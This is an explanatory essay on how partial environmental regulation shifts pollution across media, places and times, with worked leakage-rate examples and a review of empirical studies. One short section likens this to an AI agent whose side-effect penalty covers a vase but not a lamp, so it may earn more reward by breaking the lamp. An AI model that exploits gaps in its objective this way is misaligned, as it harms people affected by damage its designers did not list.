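# How partial regulation moves harm to other pollutants, places and times, and what this suggests about AI agents

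## Partial regulation and the three ways harm can move

Environmental law consists mostly of partial regulation, meaning rules that limit some forms, locations or periods of a harm and leave others unregulated. One statute covers air and another covers water, and a limit on a pollutant may apply in one county but not the next, or in summer but not in winter. A firm can comply with such a rule by polluting less or by shifting its pollution to a form, place or time that the rule does not cover. Since at least the 1990s, economists have tried to measure how often firms shift pollution and how much of a rule's benefit this undoes.

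The coal-fired power plant at Hatfield's Ferry, in south-west Pennsylvania, is a simple case of harm moving from air to water. After five states sued its owner, Allegheny Energy, over the smoke, the company installed scrubbers, which spray water and chemicals through the exhaust to trap pollutants before they leave the chimney. The scrubbers trap more than 150,000 tons of pollutants a year, according to the New York Times article *Cleansing the Air at the Expense of Waterways* (Duhigg, 2009). From June 2009 the plant discharged tens of thousands of gallons of scrubber wastewater a day into the Monongahela River, which supplies drinking water to 350,000 people. Pennsylvania had proposed limits on some of the chemicals in the wastewater but none on arsenic, chromium or nickel, although the plant's samples had contained all three.

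The company denied that any of this posed a risk. It had built a $25 million treatment works, it sent the solids to a landfill with a synthetic liner, and it expected the river to dilute the rest. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) seems to have thought the treatment respectable, since EPA (2017) lists Hatfield's Ferry among four plants on which it based one option for limiting arsenic and mercury. But Earthjustice's *Power Plant Ordered to Stop Polluting the Monongahela River* reports a later order against the plant. Earthjustice is the law firm that represented two of the groups challenging the plant's permit.

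Whatever the merits of that dispute, federal law did have a gap. EPA's *Effluent Limitations Guidelines and Standards* (2025) reports that federal rules for power-plant wastewater dated from 1982 and, for the largest waste streams, covered only suspended solids and oil and grease. The first national limits on toxic pollutants such as arsenic came in 2015. A 2024 rule then set a zero-discharge limit for scrubber wastewater, and at the end of 2025 EPA postponed the latest compliance date from 2029 to 2034.

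Displacement is an increase in an unregulated harm caused by a limit on a regulated one. At Hatfield's Ferry, the harm moved from one medium (air, water or land) to another. A firm can also swap one pollutant for another. EPA's *Environmental Assessment for Final Supplemental Effluent Limitations Guidelines and Standards* (2024) explains that some coal plants add bromide during combustion to help their equipment capture mercury, and that some of the bromide ends up in the scrubber wastewater.

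Harm can also move to another place. A company with two factories can run the one in the lightly regulated county harder, or a competitor there can pick up the customers the regulated factory loses. Harm can also move in time, to outside the compliance window, which is the period in which a regulator measures or penalises it. An owner might save the dirtiest work for days when nobody samples the air, or store waste so that it starts to leak only after the permit has lapsed.

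### The leakage rate

The usual summary of how much a rule loses to displacement is the leakage rate:

leakage rate = increase in unregulated harm ÷ cut in regulated harm

Suppose a rule makes one plant cut its emissions from 1,000 tonnes a year to 800, and plants outside the rule emit 50 tonnes more as a result. The leakage rate is 50 ÷ 200, or 25 per cent, and the net reduction is 150 tonnes. At 100 per cent leakage the rule achieves no net reduction, and above that total emissions rise. If the plants outside the rule instead copied the cleaner equipment and emitted 20 tonnes less, the leakage rate would be minus 10 per cent and the net reduction 220 tonnes. Gibson (2016), in *Regulation-induced pollution substitution*, estimated that extra air pollution at unregulated plants of the same firms offset 57 per cent of the regulated firms' cuts.

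The numerator and denominator must be in the same units, and tonnes are the easiest to get. But tonnes are a poor measure of harm when the displaced pollutant differs from the regulated one. Suppose the rate is 25 per cent in tonnes, as above, and each displaced tonne does ten times the damage of a regulated tonne. Measured in damage, the rate is 250 per cent and the rule has backfired. If each displaced tonne instead does a tenth of the damage, the rate is 2.5 per cent and the displacement is of little concern.

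Differences far larger than tenfold are common. Across the four kinds of power-plant wastewater that EPA assessed in 2024, plants discharged an estimated 806 million pounds of dissolved solids a year and 40 pounds of mercury. Removing all of the mercury would reduce the combined weight by about one part in 20 million. In tests on the golden orfe, a freshwater fish, copper killed half the animals at 0.32 milligrams per litre, while bromide required more than 7,765. By that measure, a kilogram of copper is more toxic than about 24,000 kilograms of bromide.

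Analysts can correct for this by multiplying each quantity by a toxicity weight, and EPA recommends these weighted figures as often more meaningful than pounds alone. The weights in EPA's *RSEI Toxicity Weights*, a screening tool for industrial chemicals, run from 0.02 to 1.4 billion. They cover long-term effects on human health but leave out harm to wildlife. A single weight may also not be enough, because the harm from a displaced tonne depends on where it ends up and who drinks it. Bromide, for example, is fairly harmless in a river, but downstream it reacts with the disinfectants in drinking-water plants to form by-products. Some of these are toxic, and studies have linked disinfection by-products to bladder cancer.

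### What does not count as displacement

Abatement reduces harm rather than moving it elsewhere, though the same machine often does both. If the liner under the Hatfield's Ferry landfill holds, pollutants that end up there as solids probably harm far fewer people than they did as smoke, and much of the captured tonnage may count as abated. The dissolved metals in the river don't count. Duhigg gives the captured pollutants in tons and the wastewater in gallons, so readers can't calculate a leakage rate from the article. It shows that harm can move from air to water, but gives little evidence of how much did.

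A plant can also meet a limit by producing less, which cuts its smoke and wastewater together. The drop in output can hide a shift from one medium to another. Suppose a factory makes 100 units of output and sends 100 tonnes of pollution to the air and 50 to the water. After a limit on air pollution, it makes 50 units and sends 30 tonnes to the air and 40 to the water. Total water pollution has fallen, so the totals show no displacement, but water pollution per unit of output has risen from 0.5 to 0.8 tonnes. Gibson deals with this by using the ratio of water to air emissions, which does not depend on output under certain assumptions about the plant's costs. Cutting output can also move pollution to another place, if a factory in a county with weaker rules makes the missing 50 units.

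Displacing harm is different from breaking the law. Duhigg counted 33 violations of the Clean Water Act at Hatfield's Ferry since 2006, for which the company paid less than $26,000. Those violations breached limits that applied to the plant, so the remedy was enforcement. The permit set no limit on arsenic, so only a wider rule could have restricted it. The distinction is less clear when harm moves in time. Winter pollution is legal when a limit applies only in summer. But if the limit applies all year and the monitor runs one day a week, a plant that pollutes on the other six days may well be breaking the law, even though its behaviour looks just like displacement because the harm has moved to days when nobody measures it.

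### How rules divide plants into covered and uncovered

Much of the evidence comes from the US Clean Air Act, which regulates air quality largely by county. EPA sets national air-quality standards for six common pollutants or groups of pollutants. According to EPA's *Process to Determine Whether Areas Meet the NAAQS (Designations Process)*, states and tribes then report which areas meet the standards, based largely on monitor readings, and EPA designates each area as "attainment" or "nonattainment". A county is in nonattainment if its air fails a standard at even one monitor. The state must then write a plan to meet the standard, and under that plan it issues permits that bind individual plants. According to Gibson, the designation can take up to two years and the plan another 18 to 36 months, although states sometimes start enforcing earlier.

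In a nonattainment county, the law has required plants to match the emissions rate of the cleanest plant in their industry, whatever the cost, and owners who wanted to expand had to obtain offsetting cuts from other local polluters. Curtis, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geographical Leakage of Environmental Regulation*, describe laxer rules in attainment counties. Regulators there took cost into account, and a plant could generally emit 250 tons of a pollutant a year before it counted as a major source, compared with 100 tons in a nonattainment county. The counties that most of these studies call "unregulated" are therefore only less regulated.

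EPA also makes this designation separately for each pollutant. EPA's *8-Hour Ozone (2015) Nonattainment Area Summary* listed 182 counties out of compliance with the 2015 ozone standard in March 2025, while EPA's *PM-2.5 (2012) Nonattainment Area Summary* listed 15 for the 2012 fine-particle standard in February 2026. A plant can therefore face strict rules for one pollutant and mild ones for another from the same chimney.

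An emissions trading system instead covers a list of sources. The government caps their total emissions and issues allowances, and every plant on the list must hand in one allowance for each tonne it emits. A plant that can cut emissions cheaply does so and sells its spare allowances to one that cannot. The system is meant to move pollution between plants in this way, because the cap fixes the total and trading lets the plants stay under it at the lowest cost. Gibson makes this point about a US trading programme for nitrogen oxides, where shifting emissions among plants was one of the policy's aims. Displacement in the sense used above happens when pollution moves to sources outside the cap, for instance when a buyer switches to cement from a country whose kilns need no allowances.

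### Measuring the effect, and how displacement spoils the measurement

When a rule covers only some plants, researchers can treat it as a natural experiment and compare those plants with similar ones it did not cover. The standard method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in emissions at regulated plants from before the rule to after it, and subtracts the change at unregulated plants over the same years. This removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession or a fall in the price of gas. The method assumes that emissions in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

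It also assumes that the rule leaves the comparison group alone, and displacement means precisely that it does not. Take one regulated and one unregulated plant of equal size, in tonnes a year:

| | Before | After, had there been no rule | After, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated plant | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Unregulated plant | 100 | 90 | 95 |

The rule cut emissions by 20 tonnes at the first plant and added 5 at the second, for a net cut of 15 tonnes and a leakage rate of 25 per cent. A researcher cannot observe the middle column. Difference-in-differences compares the fall of 30 tonnes at the first plant with the fall of 5 at the second, which gives an estimated effect of 25 tonnes. That is more than both the 20 tonnes cut at the regulated plant and the net cut of 15. The estimate adds the 5 displaced tonnes to the rule's benefit when it should subtract them.

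Statisticians call this a violation of the stable unit treatment value assumption, and the bias it causes can be large. In Curtis and colleagues' model, roughly 40 per cent of the apparent job loss in regulated counties was really growth in the unregulated ones. The size of the bias depends partly on how widely the displaced harm spreads. If the same 5 tonnes were shared among fifty unregulated plants, each would emit only a tenth of a tonne more, and the estimate for the regulated plant would be 20.1, which is very nearly right. But the displacement would then be almost impossible to see in any single plant's records, and a researcher could easily conclude that there was none. To find it, the researcher would need some idea of where to look, such as at other plants with the same owner.

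### The comparison with AI agents

In AI research, an agent is a system that takes actions in some environment. Its reward is a number that scores the results, and training pushes the agent to increase it. A side effect is a change the agent causes that its task does not call for and its objective does not count. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example of a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase in its way. Its designers can subtract reward for breaking the vase, but they can hardly list everything else in the room that might break, and a penalty that covers only some kinds of damage is a partial rule. The paper itself draws the link to economics, describing avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, which are costs that fall on someone other than whoever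 causes them. If the penalty covers the vase but not the lamp beside it, the robot may earn the most reward by knocking over the lamp, much as the cheaper way to clean the smoke at Hatfield's Ferry moved pollution into the river.

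## What economic theory predicts when only some harms are regulated

The waste that the scrubbers caught at Hatfield's Ferry had to go somewhere. In *Production, consumption, and externalities*, Ayres and Kneese (1969) built a general theory on that kind of observation by applying the conservation of mass to the whole economy. When people consume fuel, food and ore, the material becomes part of a lasting stock such as buildings, is recycled into production, or leaves as waste. An economy with no trade and no growing stocks must therefore discharge about as much weight as it takes in, plus the oxygen that burning adds. In *Pollution and a Better Environment*, Kneese (1968) put American inputs in 1965 at about 2.5 billion tons, excluding building stone and similar materials, and guessed that three-quarters of that weight ended up in the air.

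According to the materials balance argument, a firm that faces a limit on one outlet for its waste has to use another outlet, treat or recycle the residue, or produce less. Kneese's example is a plate of table scraps, which a household can burn, grind into the sewer or put out for collection. Similarly, a region that scrubs its chimney gases but flushes its ground-up garbage into the rivers as raw sewage gets clean air and filthy water. The reverse happens if it treats its sewage thoroughly and burns the sludge.

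But treatment can reduce harm even though mass is conserved, because it changes a substance into something less damaging, even if the product weighs more. Burning carbon monoxide, for instance, turns a poison into carbon dioxide. Kneese considered carbon dioxide harmless in the short run but warned that it was building up in the atmosphere, and it is now the regulated pollutant in much of the theory below. The materials balance shows that there will be a residue, and where it goes depends on what each outlet costs the firm.

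### A worked example

Suppose a factory produces 100 units of residue a year and releases all of it into the air at no cost. It could instead put w units into the river, at a cost of w²/2, and treat t units until they are harmless, at a cost of 3t²/2. Both costs rise faster than the quantity, as they would if the factory used its cheapest methods first. The cost of one more unit, called the marginal cost, is w for the river and 3t for treatment.

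The government now caps air emissions at 40, so the factory must find another use for 60 units. If it put all 60 in the river, the last one would cost 60, while the first treated unit would cost almost nothing. The factory therefore treats some, and it stops when the two marginal costs are equal:

w + t = 60 and w = 3t, so w = 45 and t = 15

Air pollution has fallen by 60 units, but water pollution has risen by 45, so the leakage rate is 75 per cent. Total pollution has fallen by only the 15 units that were treated. The factory's bill is 1,350.

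Whether the rule reduces total harm depends on how harmful the pollutant is in the river compared with the air. If a unit in water does 1.5 times the harm of a unit in air, total harm rises from 100 to 40 + (1.5 × 45) = 107.5, despite the 1,350 the factory spent. The rule breaks even when this ratio is 60/45, or 4/3, which is one divided by the leakage rate.

The example assumes that keeping each extra unit of pollution out of the air costs the factory money. Gibson points out that a plant would have no reason to look for another outlet if its abatement equipment cost nothing to run. In practice, the equipment uses a lot of energy and often leaves waste that is expensive to dispose of. Gibson puts these running costs at 33 to 100 per cent of the capital cost for most technologies.

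### Pricing every outlet at its damage

An obvious fix is to charge for waste sent to the river too. With a charge of 60 per unit, the factory shifts waste from the river to treatment until w + 60 = 3t, which gives w = 30 and t = 30. Total harm falls to 85. Disposal and treatment now cost 1,800, excluding the charge, which is a transfer to the government.

That improves on the cap alone, but it is wasteful, because air is still the less harmful outlet and the cap pushes 30 units out of it into water. Gibson states the standard result that the efficient policy sets a price for each medium and location equal to the damage one more unit does there. Suppose a unit in the air does damage worth 45, so that a unit in water does damage worth 67.5, and the government drops the cap and charges those amounts. The factory never uses the river, and it treats residue until 3t = 45, which is 15 units. Harm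 is again 85, at less than a fifth of the cost.

| Policy | Air | Water | Treated | Total harm | Cost of disposal and treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Cap of 40 on air | 40 | 45 | 15 | 107.5 | 1,350 |
| Same cap, charge of 60 on water | 40 | 30 | 30 | 85 | 1,800 |
| Charges of 45 on air and 67.5 on water | 85 | 0 | 15 | 85 | 337.5 |

Pricing by damage can still displace pollution. If a unit in water did only half the harm of a unit in air, the charges would be 45 for air and 22.5 for water, and the factory would put 22.5 units in the river. Total harm would fall to 73.75. The best policy would then include moving some pollution to where it does less damage.

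Setting charges based on damage requires knowing how much damage each discharge does. Muller et al., in *Environmental Accounting for Pollution*, estimated the damage per unit for six air pollutants at each of 10,000 American sources, which gives some idea of the work needed for air alone. Decades after first writing on the question, Kneese argued in Resources for the Future's *Industrial Ecology and "Getting the Prices Right"* for charges on discharges to air, water and land. Kneese conceded, however, that a full set of damage-based charges needed more information than anyone had, and that the most toxic or persistent substances might still need a ban.

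### Reading "water" as another county or another year

The same arithmetic applies when pollution moves to another place instead of into water. Suppose the factory's owner has a second factory across the county line, where no cap applies, and moving work there costs w²/2 in freight and overtime. The owner again moves 45 units and treats 15, but the harm ratio is different. Gibson notes that attainment counties have, on average, about a third of the population of nonattainment counties. If harm is proportional to population, each displaced unit does a third of the damage, and total harm falls from 100 to 55. The leakage rate is 75 per cent by weight and 25 per cent by harm.

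The two factories can have different owners. In a simple two-region model, Curtis and colleagues represent regulation as a loss of productivity in one region, which makes every plant in the other region more competitive. An unregulated plant can gain still more if its owner also has a regulated plant and can switch production between the two easily enough.

The factory can also shift harm to a later time. Suppose it can store w units of residue, at a cost of w²/2, until the cap lapses at the end of the first year. It releases 40 units that year and stores 45. In the second year it releases that year's 100 units plus the stored 45, which brings the two-year total to 185 instead of 200. The lasting reduction is therefore the 15 units it treated, although an inspector who looked only at the first year would record a cut of 60. If pollution does more damage per unit when it is concentrated, the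 extra damage in the second year could cancel even that gain.

### Substitutes, complements and the output effect

Air and water are substitutes in the example, because making it more expensive to pollute one increases pollution of the other. Two pollutants are complements if making one more expensive to emit reduces both. The relationship can vary within a single industry. Holland (2012), in *Spillovers from Climate Policy to Other Pollutants*, describes two ways a power station might respond to a price on carbon dioxide. It could switch from oil to natural gas, which usually contains less sulphur, so sulphur dioxide emissions would also fall. Or it could burn its gas at a higher temperature, which saves fuel but produces more nitrogen oxides. Yeo and Coleman (2014) show that, on farms, a price on greenhouse gases reduces nutrient runoff if carbon-heavy and nutrient-heavy inputs are complements,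 and can increase it if they are substitutes.

So far we have assumed that the factory's output is fixed. But rules raise a firm's costs, which usually makes it sell less. Economists call the resulting fall in pollution the output effect. The substitution effect is the change in pollution that would occur if output stayed the same. Two pollutants are called "net" substitutes or complements when only the substitution effect is counted, and "gross" substitutes or complements when both effects are.

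Suppose the factory in the example can also avoid residue by producing less, at a cost in lost profit of 3o²/2 for o units avoided. It now equates the marginal costs w, 3t and 3o, so it sends 36 units to the river, treats 12 and avoids the other 12. The leakage rate drops from 75 to 60 per cent. The river still gets dirtier, but only because it received nothing before the rule. At a plant that already discharged to the river, the output effect could outweigh the substitution effect and leave the river cleaner.

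Gibson's cost model separates the two effects. It treats emissions to air and water as inputs, much like labour or fuel, and writes the firm's total cost as

C = f(Q) × g(p_A, p_W, p_L)

Here Q is output, p_A and p_W are what it costs the firm to release a unit to air or water, and p_L is the price of everything else. A stricter air rule raises p_A, and the price need not be money, since it includes the cost of annoying a regulator. (A cap works in much the same way. In the example, the cap of 40 acts like a price of 45, because that is what the factory would pay to release one more unit to the air.) By a standard result, the amount of an input that a cost-minimising firm uses is the derivative of its cost with respect to that input's price. Water emissions are therefore

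W = f(Q) × ∂g/∂p_W

The output effect works through f(Q) and the substitution effect through the second term. Dividing W by the matching expression for air cancels f(Q), so Gibson can use the ratio of water to air emissions without data on output. This works only if cost is the product of a part that depends on output and a part that depends on prices.

A rise in the ratio of water to air emissions is weaker evidence of displacement than a rise in water emissions themselves, which Gibson also estimates. The ratio's response to a higher price on air emissions equals the response of water emissions minus that of air emissions, a difference called the Morishima elasticity. Air emissions fall when their price rises, so the difference can be positive even if water emissions per unit of output do not change. Gibson argues that this cannot happen with only two inputs, because less air pollution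 at the same output requires more water pollution. It can happen with a third input, such as a filter. Suppose a plant emits 100 units to the air and 10 to the water, and meets an air cap of 40 by catching 60 units in a filter and sealing them away. Its ratio rises from 0.1 to 0.25 even though its water emissions are still 10 and nothing has been displaced.

### When a rule also cuts the harm it leaves out

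In the simplest case, a power station meets a limit on one pollutant by burning less coal. It then emits less of nearly everything else that comes from coal, whether or not a rule covers it.

Holland looked for this in California, using monthly records from 178 generating units between 1997 and 2004. Twenty-nine of them were in counties that moved into or out of compliance with the federal ozone standard. Counties out of compliance face stricter limits on nitrogen oxides, and Holland estimated that this status cut these emissions by about 40 per cent, roughly half of it through lower output. Carbon dioxide, which no rule covered, fell by about 30 per cent. So did electricity output, and once Holland controlled for output, the effect on carbon dioxide was almost exactly zero, which means the units had cut carbon by running less. Most of the reduction came from older plants.

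The estimates are imprecise, and Holland could not rule out that local economic conditions changed along with the regulations. Holland also mentions that output effects may do little to reduce emissions when regulation is incomplete, and this looks like such a case. If other power stations made up for the lost output, some of the carbon emissions moved to them. Some of those stations may have been in Holland's comparison group, in which case the estimated fall is too large.

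Holland mainly wanted to study the reverse case, how a carbon price would affect nitrogen oxides, but no carbon price existed. Economic theory implies that the two cross-effects are equal for small changes, so Holland used the response of carbon to a nitrogen rule as a stand-in. The inference is loose because a nonattainment designation is not a small change.

### When the second pollutant already has a price or a cap

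Real firms seldom face just one strict rule. Fullerton and Karney (2018), in *Multiple Pollutants, Co-Benefits, and Suboptimal Environmental Policies*, study an economy-wide model in which the government raises a tax on one pollutant while another already faces either a tax or a permit system that caps it. In the model, a tax on the second pollutant works very differently from a cap.

The factory example shows why. A water cap of 30 produces the same result as the charge of 60, with 30 units sent to the river, 30 treated and total harm of 85. Suppose the government then tightens the air cap from 40 to 20. Under the charge, the factory sends 45 units to the river and treats 35, so total harm rises to 87.5. Under the water cap, it still sends 30 units to the river but treats 50, so total harm falls to 65. The charge reduced the amount sent to the river, but 75 per cent of every further cut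 in air pollution still ends up there. The water cap prevents this shift, but disposal and treatment then cost 4,200, compared with 2,850 under the charge.

A cap also blocks good spillovers. If a carbon tax leads power stations to burn less coal, they need fewer sulphur permits, so the permit price falls and other plants buy and use them. Sulphur emissions stay at the cap. Fullerton and Karney conclude that a co-benefit, meaning a gain from reducing a pollutant the policy did not target, can arise only if that pollutant is taxed. Holland cites an American simulation by Burtraw and colleagues that counted no health benefit from lower sulphur emissions because sulphur was capped.

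With a tax on the second pollutant, the sign of the co-benefit depends on whether the pollutants are substitutes or complements and whether the tax is above or below the damage. Suppose the river charge is 60. If a unit in the river does damage worth 80, cutting a unit is a net gain of 20, since society spends about 60 to avoid damage of 80. If the damage is only 40, cutting a unit is a net loss of 20. In a numerical illustration of a carbon tax on American electricity, Fullerton and Karney found that for plausible parameters the co-benefits from reducing sulphur dioxide exceeded the direct benefits from reducing carbon. Under their theory, that could not happen with a binding cap on sulphur.

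### Negative leakage

A rule can also reduce emissions at firms it does not cover. In *Negative Leakage*, Baylis, Fullerton and Karney (2014) identified a way this can happen even if nobody copies cleaner equipment. Their model has two sectors that each use carbon and a clean input such as capital or labour. The clean input is fixed in total supply but can move freely between sectors. The government raises the carbon tax in one sector, say electricity.

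Two things follow. Electricity becomes dearer, so consumers buy more of the other good, and the other sector grows and emits more. That is ordinary positive leakage. Meanwhile the electricity firms replace carbon with capital, in the form of wind turbines for instance. The capital has to come from the other sector, which shrinks and emits less. The authors call this the abatement resource effect. Putting the two together gives

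change in the other sector's emissions = α × θ × (σ_U − σ_Y) × change in the tax

with both changes in per cent. α is the taxed sector's share of the clean input, and θ is carbon's share of its costs. σ_U measures how readily consumers switch between the two goods, and σ_Y how readily the taxed firms switch from carbon to the clean input. Leakage is negative whenever σ_Y is the larger. If α is 0.5, θ is 0.2, σ_U is 0.5 and σ_Y is 1, a 10 per cent rise in the tax cuts the other sector's emissions by 0.5 per cent. Swap the two elasticities and those emissions rise by 0.5 per cent.

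Baylis, Fullerton and Karney (2013), in *Leakage, Welfare, and Cost-Effectiveness of Carbon Policy*, show that in the same model negative leakage always comes with a loss to consumers, because the other sector emits less only by losing resources and producing less. With positive leakage, the tax can sometimes leave consumers better off, if it evens out a gap between the two sectors' existing taxes. These effects on consumers exclude the benefit of lower emissions, which could easily be larger. A low leakage rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a policy is good. Leakage can also exceed 100 per cent in the model, but only if the taxed sector uses relatively little carbon, the untaxed sector uses a lot, and consumers switch readily between them.

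### What theory cannot settle

Theory alone cannot give the size of the effect, even in the one-factory example. If the marginal costs of the river and of treatment rise with slopes a and b, the leakage rate is b/(a + b). Slopes of 1 and 3 gave 75 per cent. If a better filter cut the slope for treatment from 3 to 1/3, the same cap would have a leakage rate of 25 per cent, and total harm would fall from 100 to 62.5. An outsider would therefore need to know about the filter, as well as the rule, to tell whether the cap helped.

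For the economy as a whole, leakage could be positive or negative. Carbone (2013), in *Linking Numerical and Analytical Models of Carbon Leakage*, put the abatement resource effect into a much more detailed model, fitted to data on world production and trade, and imposed a carbon tax that cut the electricity sector's emissions by 20 per cent. With standard assumptions, the leakage rate was about 9.5 per cent. Carbone then halved and doubled the parameters for how easily firms and consumers can switch between fuels, electricity and other inputs, and varied how strongly fuel supply responds to price. The leakage rate ranged from minus 8.5 to 27 per cent. Only four combinations gave a negative rate, and in all four, fuel prices were assumed not to fall when power stations buy less fuel. Baylis and colleagues make the same assumption for simplicity, and suggest that it might roughly hold for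 coal.

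## Factory records on pollution moved from air to water and land

Outsiders can't see the costs that determine whether a real plant would behave like the factory in the worked example, but they can compare what the plant released before and after a rule took effect. Large American plants have to report their releases of each chemical every year to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI). Since the 1990s, economists have searched it for pollution that moved from the air to water or land.

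### What plants report

Congress created the inventory through a 1986 right-to-know law, two years after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people living nearby, according to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*. A plant in a covered industry typically has to report if it has at least ten full-time workers and makes or processes 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or uses 10,000 pounds. The data covered 689 chemicals when Gibson used them for a 2016 draft. For each chemical it reports, a plant gives the weight it released to air, to water and to land (including landfills, waste ponds and underground wells) and the weight it sent elsewhere for treatment, recycling or disposal.

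The inventory therefore covers both air releases and the water and land releases that might replace them, but plants usually estimate these amounts from engineering models instead of measuring them. If a plant's calculation is based on a new filter working as advertised, the inventory will show a cut even if the filter is broken. EPA can fine a plant for a false report, in the past by up to $27,000 a day, but not for reporting high releases, and Gibson argues that this should reduce the temptation to under-report. That may be optimistic, since the inventory is public and a high figure can attract reporters and lawyers.

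The inventory also has no straightforward measure of output and lists some plants in the wrong location. It leaves out small plants, and it doesn't cover sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide or carbon monoxide. Changes in the reporting rules can look like changes in pollution. Reported pollution rose sixfold between 1990 and 1991 because a new law made plants report more, so Gibson discards all the data up to 1991.

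### Early studies that found little

*Cross-Media Pollution* (Sigman 1996) used reports from 1987 to 1990 on chlorinated solvents. Where rules restricted toxic air emissions, plants also generated less solvent waste, perhaps because they used less solvent. But when hazardous-waste disposal became more expensive, air emissions rose. Solvents evaporate, so a plant may be able to cut its disposal costs by letting more solvent escape into the air.

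These two results are hard to reconcile with the equal cross-effects that Holland relied on. But the theory behind them holds only for small changes, and the air rules may have led some plants to replace the solvents altogether.

Greenstone (2003), in *Estimating Regulation-Induced Substitution*, studied the iron and steel industry from 1987 to 1997. Plants in nonattainment counties reduced their total releases of the regulated pollutants, with about equal reductions to air and to all other media. Greenstone had no data on output, so some of the fall could reflect plants making less steel, although there were signs that emissions per unit of output also fell. Gamper-Rabindran (2009) studied volatile organic compounds from chemical makers, using the number of employees as a stand-in for output. According to Gibson, that study also found no increase in releases to other media.

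### Gibson's study of plants near failing monitors

In the final version of Gibson's study, published in 2019, the result was very different. Plants regulated for particulates increased their water releases by 105 per cent and their ratio of water to air releases by 177 per cent.

Gibson differed from earlier studies mainly in which plants counted as regulated. Those studies counted every plant in a nonattainment county. But a county fails a standard when its worst monitor does, so the state has good reason to concentrate on the plants near that monitor and leave the others alone. Auffhammer and colleagues (2009) had found that nonattainment status reduced pollution by 11 to 14 per cent at failing monitors and had no effect at the average monitor.

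Gibson found a similar pattern in plants' own reports. Plants right beside a failing monitor released about 40 per cent less into the air than their history and the national trend would suggest, and the gap disappeared about one kilometre away. Gibson therefore counts a plant as regulated only if it stood within 1.07 kilometres of a failing monitor in a nonattainment county the year before. Only about one in twenty annual plant reports from nonattainment counties meets that test. A plant that qualifies counts as regulated in every later year, because states must keep most of the rules in place after the air improves.

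Gibson also compares levels of pollution instead of annual growth rates. Suppose a plant cuts its releases by 40 per cent in its second regulated year and holds them there for eight more years. Its releases are lower in nine of the ten years, but they fall from one year to the next only once. Comparing levels would show a drop of nearly 40 per cent, while comparing growth rates would show an average decline of about 5 per cent a year, which is hard to distinguish from normal year-to-year variation. Using the ratio of water to air releases removes the effect of changes in output.

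The 2016 draft has the same central estimate for water as the published paper and gives more detail. Air releases at regulated plants fell by 38 per cent. The margin of error on the water figure is wide enough to allow anything from a 6 per cent increase to a near-quadrupling. The estimate also depends on the distance cutoff:

| Distance from failing monitor | Change in air releases | Change in water releases | Water result significant at the 5 per cent level? |
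|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.97 km | −43% | +65% | No |
| Under 1.02 km | −40% | +90% | No |
| Under 1.07 km | −38% | +105% | Yes |
| Under 1.12 km | −34% | +72% | No |
| Under 1.17 km | −30% | +46% | No |

Moving the 1.07-kilometre cutoff by 50 metres in either direction makes the water result statistically insignificant, while the air result stays significant at every distance. Gibson derived the cutoff from the air data, so there is no reason to think it was chosen to produce a large water effect. Still, the sign of the water estimate is much more certain than its size.

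One of Gibson's checks supports the idea that the air rules caused the increase. Some plants near failing monitors release nothing to the air, so an air rule should not affect them, and their water releases showed no clear change. The timing of the drop in air releases is less reassuring. Gibson describes air releases as roughly flat before regulation, but in the year before the county's designation they were already 33 per cent below the plants' earlier level, a drop about as large as in the third year of regulation. Both estimates are imprecise, and the earlier dip could easily be due to chance.

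The effect on land releases is very uncertain. The central estimate is a 21 per cent increase, but the data are also consistent with a 60 per cent fall or a quadrupling. In the results by industry, which Gibson calls merely suggestive, land releases rose by 214 per cent at wood-products plants and 474 per cent at utilities, and fell by 78 per cent in primary metals.

The fall in air releases of metals also seems too small to explain the rise in water releases. Water releases rose by 219 per cent, while air releases fell by only 4 per cent. The average plant in the data releases about six times as much to air as to water, so moving 4 per cent of its air releases into water would increase its water releases by only about a quarter. The true cut in air releases may have been much larger, which the margin of error just about allows, or some of the metal in the water may otherwise have gone to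 land.

### Pollution moved to the same firm's other plants

Gibson also found that regulating an average plant increased air releases by 11 per cent at the same firm's unregulated plants. In an earlier version, *Dirty and perverse* (Gibson, 2014), the estimate was 17 per cent, enough for total emissions to rise. In the 2016 draft it was 13 per cent, which produced the 57 per cent offset mentioned earlier. If the rest of that calculation still holds, the published 11 per cent implies an offset of about 49 per cent.

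The offset is large because there are many more unregulated plants. In Gibson's data, the average regulated firm had 1.4 regulated plants and 21 others in the same broad industry that could take on extra work. The regulated plants together cut about 4,770 pounds of air releases a year, and the others together added 2,740. When Gibson replaced the regulated plants in the analysis with plants more than eight kilometres from a failing monitor, the effect disappeared, as expected if those plants faced no real pressure. With a narrower definition of an industry, the estimate was about the same size but no longer statistically significant.

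The comparison covers only existing plants. Samy Soliman (2020) points out that a firm can also move a whole facility to an unregulated area.

The estimate for water changed even more between drafts. Gibson reported a 42 per cent rise in the ratio of water to air releases in 2014 and a 177 per cent rise in the published paper. The 2014 draft used a wider cutoff of two kilometres and data that ended four years earlier. The cutoff probably explains some of the difference, because it counts many plants as regulated even though regulators seem to have left them alone.

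### Why the studies disagree

If Gibson is right, the earlier studies had little chance of finding a shift. If water releases doubled at one plant in twenty and did not change at the rest, the average rise across the county would be only about 4 per cent. When Gibson repeated the analysis using whole counties, as the earlier studies had done, the estimate was a 9 per cent fall in water releases, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, which is too wide to detect a 4 per cent rise. Similarly, when Gibson analysed growth rates instead of levels, the estimated effect on air releases shrank from 38 per cent to about 5 per cent.

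So we can learn little from the earlier null results about plants beside failing monitors. For the typical plant in a nonattainment county, though, "no sign of a shift to water" is still a fair summary, because Gibson's county-wide estimate is precise enough to make an average increase in water releases of more than about 6 per cent unlikely.

The studies also cover different substances. A plant can stop using a solvent and have nothing left to move, but a steelworks can't stop using metal. Sigman's finding that air rules reduced waste may therefore be correct for solvents but offer little evidence about particulates. For metals, though, Greenstone and Gibson reached opposite conclusions in overlapping industries, and their difference in method is the more likely explanation.

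None of this shows that the 105 per cent is accurate. It shows only that the older studies don't contradict it.

### How much pollution a doubling represents

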